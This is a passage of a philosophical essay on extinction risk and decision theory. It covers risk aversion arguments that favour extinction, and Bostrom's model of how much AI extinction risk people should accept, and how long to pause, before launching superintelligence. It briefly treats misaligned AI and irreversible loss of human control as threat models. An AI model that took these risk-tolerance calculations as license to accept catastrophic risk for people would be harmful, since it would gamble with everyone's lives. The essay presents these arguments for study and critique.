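None of this determines how many deaths humanity's survival is worth. Few people would let a stranger die to save the Great Sphinx, even if they value it for its own sake. Humanity is presumably worth far more than the Sphinx, but Frick's argument does not establish how much more. In Parfit's comparison, a conservative can explain why killing the last 83 million people would be a different kind of loss from killing the first 8.2 billion. But the conservative has no sum of value to compare the two losses with, and so must judge separately whether it would be a greater one.

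## How decision theory treats separate and shared risks of death

Suppose 100 people each face a 1% risk of dying this year. If the risks are independent, like those of heart attacks in different towns, one person's death doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If the risk is shared, like that of a ship going down with everyone aboard, either all 100 die or none do. In both cases, the expected number of deaths is one. But the chance that all 100 die is 1 in 10²⁰⁰ when the risks are independent and 1 in 100 when the risk is shared. The chance that everyone survives is 37% in the independent case and 99% in the shared one.

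Ordinary risks of death are nearly independent of one another. If 8.3 billion people each faced a separate 1% risk, about 83 million would die, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than 20,000. If they all shared a single 1% risk, there would be a 99% chance that nobody died from it and a 1% chance that everyone did.

People who care only about their own survival have no reason to prefer separate risks to a shared one, since their own chance of dying is the same. The same is true of a planner who adds up the expected life-years of the living. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) compare several more refined rules, including prioritarian ones, which give extra weight to people who are badly off. But any rule that evaluates each person's prospects separately and then adds up the results ranks the two risks equally, because the number of people who die together does not affect the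 sum.

Total utilitarians who expect future lives to be good will prefer the independent risks, because only the shared risk threatens later generations. If losing those generations is as bad as *F* deaths, the shared risk is worse by the equivalent of *F*/100 expected deaths. People who value successors for the sake of the living, or humanity for its own sake, share this preference. Someone who doesn't value successors can also prefer independent risks because they are averse to large numbers of deaths or to risk in general.

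### How mortality and extinction affect patience

Economists usually give later benefits less weight than immediate ones, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. One reason to discount later benefits is that people may not live to enjoy them. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines whether extinction risk affects the discount rate in the same way as ordinary mortality, using a model that leaves out every other reason for discounting.

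They write *M* for the yearly chance of extinction and *m* for the chance that a given person dies in a year that humanity survives. For simplicity, *m* is the same at every age. A person then survives one year with probability (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), and *t* years with that probability multiplied by itself *t* times. If *u*ₜ is the benefit they would get from what they consume in year *t*, their expected lifetime benefit is

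*u*₀ + (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)*u*₁ + (1 − *M*)²(1 − *m*)²*u*₂ + …

Each year of delay multiplies the weight by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*). A selfish person therefore discounts at about *m* + *M*, since it makes no difference to them which of the two risks kills them.

Suppose the person cares equally about every member of a family line, or dynasty, too large to die out by chance. While humanity survives, births add a fraction *b* to the dynasty each year and deaths remove a fraction *m*, so its size changes by a factor of (1 + *b*)(1 − *m*). The yearly weight becomes (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*), and the discount rate is about *M* + *m* − *b*. If births exactly replace deaths, (1 + *b*)(1 − *m*) equals 1 and the discount rate is about *M*.

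A mortality risk of 1.25% a year corresponds to an average life of 80 years. The table shows the weight of a benefit that arrives in 100 years, first with an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and then with 0.9 percentage points added to either the mortality risk or the extinction risk.

| Yearly risks | Selfish person | Dynasty of constant size |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 1.25%, *M* = 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.90 |
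| *m* = 2.15%, *M* = 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| *m* = 1.25%, *M* = 1% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Extra mortality doesn't change the dynasty's patience as long as births keep up, but extra extinction risk makes it much less patient. Growiec and Prettner describe reproduction as a hedge against individual death, and nothing comparable protects against extinction. This is a formal version of the survivors reading of "we all die anyway". However, reproduction is a complete hedge only for someone who thinks a newborn's consumption fully makes up for a dead person's. On the deprivation account, the dead person has still lost something, and a presentist would not count the newborn's gain at all.

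Growiec and Prettner also consider natural selection, under which a child only partly replaces a parent because it carries about half of each parent's genes. If a child counts as half a replacement, the weight in the first row becomes 0.48, between the other two. They quote the economist Arthur Robson, who argued that evolution favours independent gambles over shared ones with the same odds. Suppose each member of a lineage has an even chance of leaving one or three offspring. If the chances are independent, a large lineage doubles every generation and so quadruples in two. If all members have the same outcome in each generation, one good and one bad generation only triple the lineage. If all members leave no offspring in even one generation, the lineage ends, however much it grew before.

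The dynasty's discount rate also depends on population growth. Births currently exceed deaths by about 0.8% of the population a year. If that continued, a benefit to everyone alive in a century would count about twice as much as the same benefit to everyone today, because more than twice as many people would enjoy it. Someone who cared about average rather than total wellbeing would still discount at *M*.

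By contrast, if everyone knew that humanity would end in exactly 150 years, a selfish person would discount the years before then at *m* alone, just as if there were no extinction date. In this model, people discount future benefits because those benefits might never arrive, and a known extinction date adds no doubt about benefits due before it.

### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging extinction risk could be self-defeating. People who come to think extinction is more likely will discount the future more heavily, so they will be less willing to make investments that pay off later, including investments in preventing extinction. Neglecting prevention would then increase the risk. They make an exception for an intervention that people believe will lower the risk itself.

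That exception covers most of what people would call prevention, so the paradox needs testing on cases where spending lowers *M*. Suppose each year of humanity's survival is worth *v* to a dynasty of constant size. This leaves out economic growth, which Growiec and Prettner treat in a separate model. If this year's *v* is certain, the future is worth *v*/*M*, as in Thorstad's model, or 500*v* at a risk of 0.2% a year and 100*v* at 1%.

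| What the spending achieves | Gain if *M* is 0.2% | Gain if *M* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit of *v* in 100 years, with no effect on *M* | 0.82*v* | 0.37*v* |
| Cuts this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points | 0.5*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Halves the risk in every year | 500*v* | 100*v* |
| Removes this year's risk completely | *v* | *v* |
| Lowers the risk in every year to 0.1% | 500*v* | 900*v* |

The paradox holds for projects that would do nothing to prevent extinction, such as a reservoir or a university. It also holds for some reductions in risk. Halving the risk in every year is worth less in the more dangerous world, because the remaining 0.5% a year would still cut the future short. Removing a single year's risk is worth *v* however large the risk was, because its size cancels out, as Thorstad found for centuries. But if spending can bring the risk down to a fixed low level, people have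 more reason to spend when the danger is greater.

In all of these cases, acknowledging the risk makes prevention at least as attractive as denying it would, because someone who believes that *M* is zero sees nothing to gain from reducing it. The effect on patience is also small compared with the impatience people already show. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments that puts adults' average discount rate at about 33% a year, and macroeconomists typically use about 5%. Adding 0.1 percentage points for extinction would barely change either figure. Growiec and Prettner also suggest that people dismiss extinction risk because it has never materialised, which seems a likelier explanation for neglect than reduced patience.

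### Fair risks and large catastrophes

A planner might also care how fairly a risk is spread. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this preference has an awkward consequence for anyone who evaluates policies only by the number of deaths.

Two people are enough to show why. Let *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(2) be the values of outcomes with no deaths, one death and two. A policy that is certain to kill Ruth and spare Sam has the value *u*(1). A policy that exposes each of them to an independent 50% risk leads to no deaths a quarter of the time, one death half the time and two deaths a quarter of the time. Preferring the equal risks means that

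¼*u*(0) + ½*u*(1) + ¼*u*(2) > *u*(1).

Subtracting ½*u*(1) from both sides and doubling gives

½*u*(0) + ½*u*(2) > *u*(1).

The planner must therefore also prefer an even chance that both die to the certainty that exactly one does. This is the opposite of catastrophe aversion, which treats two deaths together as more than twice as bad as one. Applied to the whole world, the same preference means choosing a 1% chance that everyone dies over the certain deaths of 83 million people. Wanting to treat people fairly would then be a reason to accept some risk of extinction in order to reduce ordinary deaths.

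*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) compares the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of *N* with an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each person. With 100 people, the independent risks carry a 26% chance of two or more deaths. The results suggest that a majority are averse to catastrophe rather than drawn to Keeney's kind of equity.

The conflict disappears if the planner considers more than the number of deaths. Tossing a coin to decide whether Ruth or Sam dies gives each a 50% risk, and only one can die. This is much fairer than choosing Ruth, but a planner who considers only the number of deaths must treat the two policies as equally good. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) therefore values the fairness of the process separately from the number of deaths and from how equally the deaths fall. For example, one death could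 count as a harm of 1 and two deaths as a harm of 3, with a penalty of 1 added if one person bears the whole risk.

| Policy | Chance of 0, 1 or 2 deaths | Expected harm from deaths | Unfairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth dies | 0, 100%, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A coin decides who dies | 0, 100%, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent 50% risks | 25%, 50%, 25% | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Shared 50% risk | 50%, 0, 50% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

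A planner with these values wants equal risks and is also averse to catastrophes. Wanting people to end up equally well off is harder to combine with an aversion to catastrophes, because it gives the planner a reason to prefer the shared risk, under which Ruth and Sam always meet the same fate. By that standard, extinction is perfectly fair. *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989) shows which combinations of such principles are consistent.

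Catastrophe aversion can mean letting more people die on average. With the harms in the table, the planner would accept one certain death to avoid a 40% chance of two deaths, although the expected number of deaths in that gamble is 0.8.

Assuming that harm rises faster than the number of deaths does little to distinguish extinction from other enormous disasters. If harm rises with the square of the number of deaths, a war that kills 99% of people does 98% as much harm as one that kills everyone. Parfit's judgment that killing the last 1% makes a greater difference than killing the first 99% therefore has to be based on what would come after the war.

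### Risk aversion about humanity's future

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes of any kind. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates it with Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She is certain to see 49 species at one nature reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable. Because Sheila enjoys each new species equally, her choice can't be explained in the usual way, by saying that each extra bird (or extra year of life) adds less than the one before.

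In Buchak's theory, a gamble's score is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the score is the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the second reserve scores only 100 × (½)² = 25.

If a planner applies this function to the number of survivors among the original 100 people, the shared risk scores 100 × 0.99² = 98.0 and the independent risks score about 98.5, so a planner who is risk averse about the total prefers independent risks. If the planner instead applies the function to each person's own chance of survival and then adds up the results, both cases score 98.0. The order of these two steps matters when the planner is choosing on behalf of other people.

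Pettigrew uses the theory to challenge longtermists, who generally want to reduce the risk of extinction. His model has four possible futures. In the best, ten billion people at a time live extremely happy lives for a billion years. In the worst, the same number live in misery for as long. He measures value in years of extremely happy life. The final column uses *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, a moderate level of risk aversion at which Sheila would consider 35 species for certain about as good as an even chance of 100.

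| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Risk-weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 100 trillion | 0.32 trillion |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | nearly 99% | 0.1 trillion | 0.1 trillion |
| Extinction this century | 10⁴ | 1% | 100 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |

The expected value is enormous and positive, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Risk aversion cuts the weight of the happy future by a factor of about 300 and increases the weight of the miserable one by half. The total falls to about −1.1 trillion, so certain extinction would score higher. Mogensen calculates that extinction starts to score higher at an exponent of about 1.38.

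Ordinary mortality hardly affects this result. Even if extinction took another 330 billion excellent life-years from the living, the case for survival would still be more than 700 billion such years short. A presentist can ignore the argument, since nobody now alive is assumed to live through either billion-year future.

Pettigrew finds that the conclusion does not depend on how likely extinction is at the start, but is more sensitive to the values assigned to the possible futures. With an exponent of 1.5, the advice reverses if the happy future is made three times as valuable, perhaps because of its art and science, but with an exponent of 1.6 it does not reverse even at eight times. Pettigrew does not recommend acting on the argument. He says he does not know what overall conclusion to draw, and expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's ethical assumptions.

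### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far, the argument applies only to people who are risk averse. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew describes eight roped hikers whose leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to climb a dangerous stretch. All eight value the summit and fear injury to the same degree, but three are too risk averse to continue. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even though the other five would go on. Buchak had proposed that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them using the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew makes the weaker claim that we should give extra weight to the more risk-averse attitudes among the people affected. He argues that even a bold decision-maker should be cautious on behalf of future people, because many of them will probably be risk averse.

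In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to Pettigrew in *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) give a different reason for the hikers' leader to turn back. They argue that people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how risk averse the patient is.

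Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that deferring to future people's attitudes can make every option wrong. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who would be risk averse and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a different child in her thirties, who would love risk and be certain of a satisfactory life. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude favours the other choice, because the risk-averse child would prefer the certain life and the risk-loving child would prefer the gamble. Pettigrew could reply that his argument needs only that every possible future population would be risk averse on the whole. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt this, and even if it is true, populations that are risk averse to different degrees could raise the same problem.

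In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) raises a further objection about the order of the two steps in the survivor calculation. He imagines a lottery with 100 tickets that affects two people, both of whom use *r*(*p*) = *p*². In a version with welfare levels from his earlier survey, the options are as follows.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
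|---|---|---|---|
| Option P: Afryea | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Option P: Beom-seok | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Option Q: Afryea | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Option Q: Beom-seok | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Afryea scores P at 1.99 and Q at 2, and Beom-seok scores P at 0.02 and Q at 0.05, so both prefer Q. But the total welfare is the same under P and Q whichever ticket comes up. If P gave each of them a thousandth more, it would guarantee a higher total than Q, but both would still prefer Q. A planner who applies risk aversion to total welfare, as Pettigrew does, would then choose P against the wishes of everyone affected.

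Pettigrew answers that any sensible way of maximising total welfare will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Mogensen agrees but thinks this undermines the reason for adopting other people's caution. If that reason is respect for them, the planner should add up how each person evaluates their own prospects, and so choose Q.

However, that method breaks down for the long-term future. Someone who will exist only in some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so the planner cannot evaluate the gamble from their point of view. Some philosophers would assign them zero welfare in the outcomes where they don't exist, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who never exist have a welfare level. If the planner counts only people who are certain to exist, most of the long-term future drops out of the calculation. This problem does not affect Pettigrew's original conclusion about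 risk-averse individuals, but it removes much of the support for imposing their caution on everyone else.

### Whether risk aversion really favours extinction

Even a very risk-averse person has better options than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift any given probability from a miserable future to a good one than to extinction. Working against permanent tyranny or factory farming might do this. Peaceful extinction would require nearly everyone to choose not to have children, which is very unlikely, and more violent routes such as war would also make a miserable future more likely if people survived. This is a strong practical reply, but it does not show that the miserable future deserves less weight, or that extinction would be worse than survival if those were the only two options.

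Their other example raises a doubt about the decision theory itself. Two planets each have a 70% chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100, and they will share a fate. An extinct planet is worth 0. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², letting one civilisation continue scores −2, so a risk-averse humanity would choose to end its own. It can do so now, or wait to see whether it can also reach the other planet and end civilisation there, which has a 50% chance of being feasible.

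Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the other planet, from 30% to 15%, and of a utopia, from 70% to 35%. Under the theory, waiting scores −15.5 and going extinct now scores −2, so waiting is worse even though the theory rejects the original gamble. Because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank, adding a middle outcome reduces the utopia's weight more than the dystopia's. This kind of risk aversion gives no reason to keep humanity going for longer, although a desire to prevent suffering would.

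Mogensen questions whether extinction is the safe option. Other animals would live on, and another technological species or an AI system with alien values might take humanity's place. Pettigrew replies that including other minds adds to both the possible suffering and the possible happiness. But if those minds could outlive us, extinction also has an uncertain outcome.

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe has a similar effect. Suppose a risk-averse person with *r*(*p*) = *p*² can add either 2 units of welfare to the world for certain, or 1 or 4 with equal probability. Taken alone, the gamble scores 1.75, so they choose the certain 2. Now suppose the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The certain option scores 5.4 and the gamble 5.57, so the same person takes the gamble. The extra risk matters less because the total was already uncertain.

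Mogensen applies this to Pettigrew's four futures. He supposes a 60% chance that there is no life beyond Earth, a 20% chance that life elsewhere adds 10²⁵ units of happiness, and a 20% chance that it adds 10²⁵ units of suffering. Either amount is a million times more than is at stake on Earth. Survival then ranks above extinction for whole-number exponents up to 21. He calls these assumptions very crude, and they make the value of preventing extinction depend on guesses about life on other planets. Someone who is confident that life exists only on Earth, or who thinks welfare elsewhere should not affect the decision, cannot use this reply.

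## Calculations that trade extinction risk for longer lives

Pettigrew's billion-year futures contain almost nobody who is alive today. Bostrom instead considers a benefit to people alive today, who could stop ageing if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) developed the technology. He calculates how much extinction risk they should accept for that benefit, and how long they should wait before taking the risk.

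Other writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers the comparison to his heart patient because a person can refuse to play roulette and walk away unharmed, which the patient cannot do. He adopts a person-affecting stance for this paper only and leaves an impersonal analysis to future work. He does not retract the argument of *Astronomical Waste*. In online discussion of the new paper, he said he would not endorse its stance all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

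### When a gamble lengthens expected life

Suppose people must either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. If they never do, the average person has 40 years left. If they launch it and it works, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average, though half of them would die within about 970. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

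(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%.

The limit depends mainly on how much people would gain from success. If success adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years would also be twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 67%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

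The rule also assumes that everyone benefits if the launch succeeds. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%. Some critics add that a failed launch could do worse than kill people, for instance by leaving them in permanent servitude. If those lives lasted as long as the good ones and were as bad as the good ones were good, each percentage point of that risk would count as much as two points of extinction risk. A misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with ours, could also leave many people alive and well, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable probability of misalignment could be even higher than 97%.

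### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when further research has made the system safer. To find the best date, Bostrom assumes everyone has a constant yearly risk of death, *m*₀, before the launch and a lower one, *m*₁, after a successful one. An average remaining life of 40 years corresponds to *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and an average of 1,400 years to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. A launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀, and this risk shrinks at a continuous rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *p*₀exp(−*rt*). If it falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), about 0.105.

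A person's expected remaining life, if the launch comes after *t* years, is

*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)]/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*)[1 − *p*₀exp(−*rt*)]/*m*₁.

The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. At the best date, a slightly longer wait neither adds to *E* nor subtracts from it. Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling common factors gives

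*m*₁ − *m*₀ + *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)exp(−*rt*) = 0,

and solving for *t* gives

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

The same result implies launching once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%. Another year of research saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take that year only while the risk is above the threshold. The rule therefore implies waiting about 0.7 years if the risk starts at 20%, and about 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. The table applies the formula to other rates of progress.

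| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the danger is extreme, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. The table also shows the risk that remains on the best date. At 10% a year, people who follow the rule accept a risk of 18.6%, slightly more than the one-in-six risk of a round of Russian roulette.

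Waiting longer would make extinction much less likely, at a modest loss of expected life. If the risk of extinction starts at 50%, launching after 9.4 years gives the average person about 910 more expected years of life. Waiting 20 years instead would reduce the risk at launch to about 6% and the expected years to about 813. Someone willing to give up about a tenth of their expected life to make humanity's survival more likely should therefore wait roughly twice as long as the formula implies.

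The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. With a constant risk of 2.5% a year, 22% of people now alive would be dead within ten years. At the actual death rate of 7.7 per thousand, about 8% would be. The two differ because most real deaths come late in life, whereas the model spreads them evenly across ages.

Bostrom does not make this correction, but it lengthens the wait considerably. The best launch date depends on how fast people are dying around that time, so the actual death rate can replace *m*₀ in the formula. The risk should then fall to about 6% before launch, which takes about 11 years from an initial risk of 20% and about 20 years from 50%. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, a case that seemed to call for a launch within months would justify waiting about a decade.

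### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom adds several complications to the basic model. The table applies his equations to a risk that falls by 10% a year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| Later years count for 3% less per year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
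| Life after success is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | about 1 year | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

The 3% discount rate reflects only impatience, since the model already accounts for the chance of dying. It lengthens the wait because most of the benefits of success are centuries away, while a failed launch would take away years people would otherwise live soon. But if success would greatly improve daily life, impatience shortens the wait, because people want the better life to begin sooner. If life after success is twice as good, the wait starting from 50% is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it.

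Making life after success even better changes the wait surprisingly little. If it were ten times as good, people would still wait about 4.1 years, and if it were infinitely good, they would wait 3.6. Once life after success is good enough, only the chance of reaching it matters, and a short wait improves that chance.

Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, because additional years have diminishing value to them. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics on which the value of a lifespan grows roughly with its length to the power of 0.74. A person with those preferences would accept the coin toss only if winning multiplied their remaining years by more than about 2.5. Applying the same curve to the simple choice between launching now and never launching lowers the limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%, because 1,400 years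 is still worth many times more than 40.

The limit on acceptable risk would be much lower for a person who saw little point in living beyond a normal lifespan. If 1,400 years were only twice as good for them as 40, the limit would be 50%. Bostrom discusses a similar view, that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years. He thinks this view appeals to people largely because old age now brings illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which successful superintelligence is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These are good reasons not to assume that old people have had enough of life, but they are weaker evidence about how much people would value a ninth century of life, because nobody has lived that long.

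### Old and young

Averaging across a population hides a conflict between its younger and older members. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low risk of death that is assumed for everyone after a successful launch. Waiting a few years barely reduces her life expectancy, so she should want the risk of extinction to become very small before a launch. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch once the risk of extinction has fallen to about 48%, again assuming that it falls by 10% a year. Bostrom notes that people who are poor, ill or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

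He argues that giving priority to the worse off would therefore usually bring the best date forward, although the effect depends on who counts as worse off:

- If people with few years left are worse off, the old get extra weight and the best date moves earlier.
- If people who have lived fewer years so far are worse off, the young get extra weight and it moves later.
- If people with short lives overall are worse off, the effect varies with age and country, but in rich countries it probably moves the date earlier.
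- If a life is complete at seventy, the young get extra weight, since they may never reach that age, and the date moves much later.

Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived fewer years strengthens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 of the same genetic disease, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug just because he has lived fewer years.

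This case for haste depends on judging how well off people are by how they would fare without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead judge by how their lives actually turn out. A failed launch would kill every five-year-old, and each would have had one of the shortest lives of all. Giving extra weight to the shortest lives would then be a reason to wait, particularly if anti-ageing treatments mainly helped people who had already lived seventy years.

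### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom next separates the time it takes to develop a system capable of superintelligence from a deliberate pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then experiment on it and use it in their work. Very rapid progress might last for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, after which the easier problems would run out.

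An example based on the basic formula shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose a finished system has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and research reduces this risk at a rate of 90% a year for about four months and 10% a year after that. At the faster rate, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above 1%, which it is for the whole four months. At the slower rate, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 18.6%. The risk has already fallen to 15% when the slower rate begins, so the best pause lasts about four months.

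Across a range of such scenarios, Bostrom often finds that the best pause lasts a few months or a few years. In many of them, it is also better to speed up development beforehand so that the period of rapid safety research begins sooner. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends on researchers being able to learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors, and still being able to stop once they have it. If competition makes a pause impossible, developers who hurried will have given up safety research without gaining anything in return.

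Developments outside AI could also change the best launch date. If almost-finished systems made wars or engineered diseases more likely, waiting would become more dangerous. If medicine were about to slow ageing by 90% without superintelligence, most people could wait 50 years for a much safer launch. Critics objected that Bostrom considers such a breakthrough only as a variation and never estimates how likely it is. He agreed in discussion that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people at very low temperatures after death, would justify a longer wait, but pointed out that progress on ageing had been slow and that few people sign up for preservation.

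People also don't know how dangerous a finished system would be. In another version of the model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and developers test the system each time research has cut the remaining risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk at that moment. Such tests easily distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but are less informative when the possible risks are close. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 10% or 80%, a single pass raises the probability that it is the safer kind to 82%. If the possible risks are 10% and 20%, a pass raises it only to 53%. The tests are useful only if those in charge are willing to act on the results. Bostrom concludes that people should use the results to decide when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance, launching early if the system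 keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing.

The formula also treats the speed of safety research as known, though nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem by modeling an AI company that divides its growing computing power between serving customers, improving its models and safety research. A regulator wants to promise both that the monthly chance of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that development will finish at most a year late. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, which need not kill everyone.

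In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. To stay under the risk ceiling, research has to make the final model about 57 times safer, which means halving the danger nearly six times. Even if all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were only half as productive, no policy could stay under the ceiling within the 30 months. One feasible plan, which does the safety work first and then follows the full-speed development schedule, leaves an 8% risk at the lowest productivity for which it still works.

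Gan does not count the people who would die of ordinary causes during the delay. On Bostrom's accounting, including them would hardly affect the decision, because a year's delay would deprive at most 2.5% of the living of their chance at a longer life, while the risk of catastrophe would fall by 67 percentage points. It is harder to decide what a regulator should do if safety research might be too weak to reduce the risk that much.

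Bostrom says his models do not on their own support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, including secret development in less careful countries, a shift towards military projects, and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up.

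### What humanity's future does to the threshold

Steven Levy objected in a *Wired* interview, quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, that if AI killed everyone, no more people would be born. Bostrom replied that he had been very concerned about that, but that this paper asks a different question. Readers who care even a little about later generations will still want to know how much including them would change the result.

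The following extension of the simple rule is not Bostrom's. Let *F* be the value of humanity's future after the people now alive, measured in life-years per living person. Suppose for now that this future is safe if nobody launches superintelligence. Not launching is then worth 40 + *F* and launching is worth (1 − *x*)(1,400 + *F*), so launching is better only if

*x* < 1,360/(1,400 + *F*).

The table also shows the best time to launch if people can wait, assuming the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

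| *F*, in life-years per living person | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 1,400 | 49% | 17 years | 8.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 63 years | 0.07% |

A modest concern for posterity barely changes the limit. If people would give up five years of their own lives for humanity to continue, as in the earlier illustration based on Kolodny's question, *F* is 5 and the limit stays at about 97%. Even if they would give up all 40 of their remaining years, the limit falls only to 94%, because the possible gain in lifespan is so much larger than what they have now.

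At the other extreme, if humanity lasted ten million more years with today's population, *F* would be ten million on the total view and the limit would be about one in 7,400. Bostrom's rule is therefore fairly robust for someone who values successors only as much as their own present life, but useless to a total utilitarian who expects a long and happy future.

The assumption that humanity is safe without superintelligence is doubtful, and dropping it can raise the limit considerably. If humanity has only a probability *s* of surviving other dangers, and successful superintelligence would remove them, the limit becomes [1,360 + (1 − *s*)*F*]/(1,400 + *F*). With *F* at 100,000 and *s* at 90%, it rises from 1.3% to 11%. For very large values of *F*, the limit approaches 1 − *s*, so the years gained by the living become negligible and the choice depends only on which course is more likely to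 preserve humanity. A total utilitarian could therefore have a reason to launch eventually.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk *x* could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence is launched. Suppose that 97% of people, chosen at random, were certain to die and the other 3% would live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies, and slightly more than the 40 years people have now. The rule therefore permits a launch that would kill about eight billion people so that 250 million could live much longer, which almost anyone would consider monstrous.

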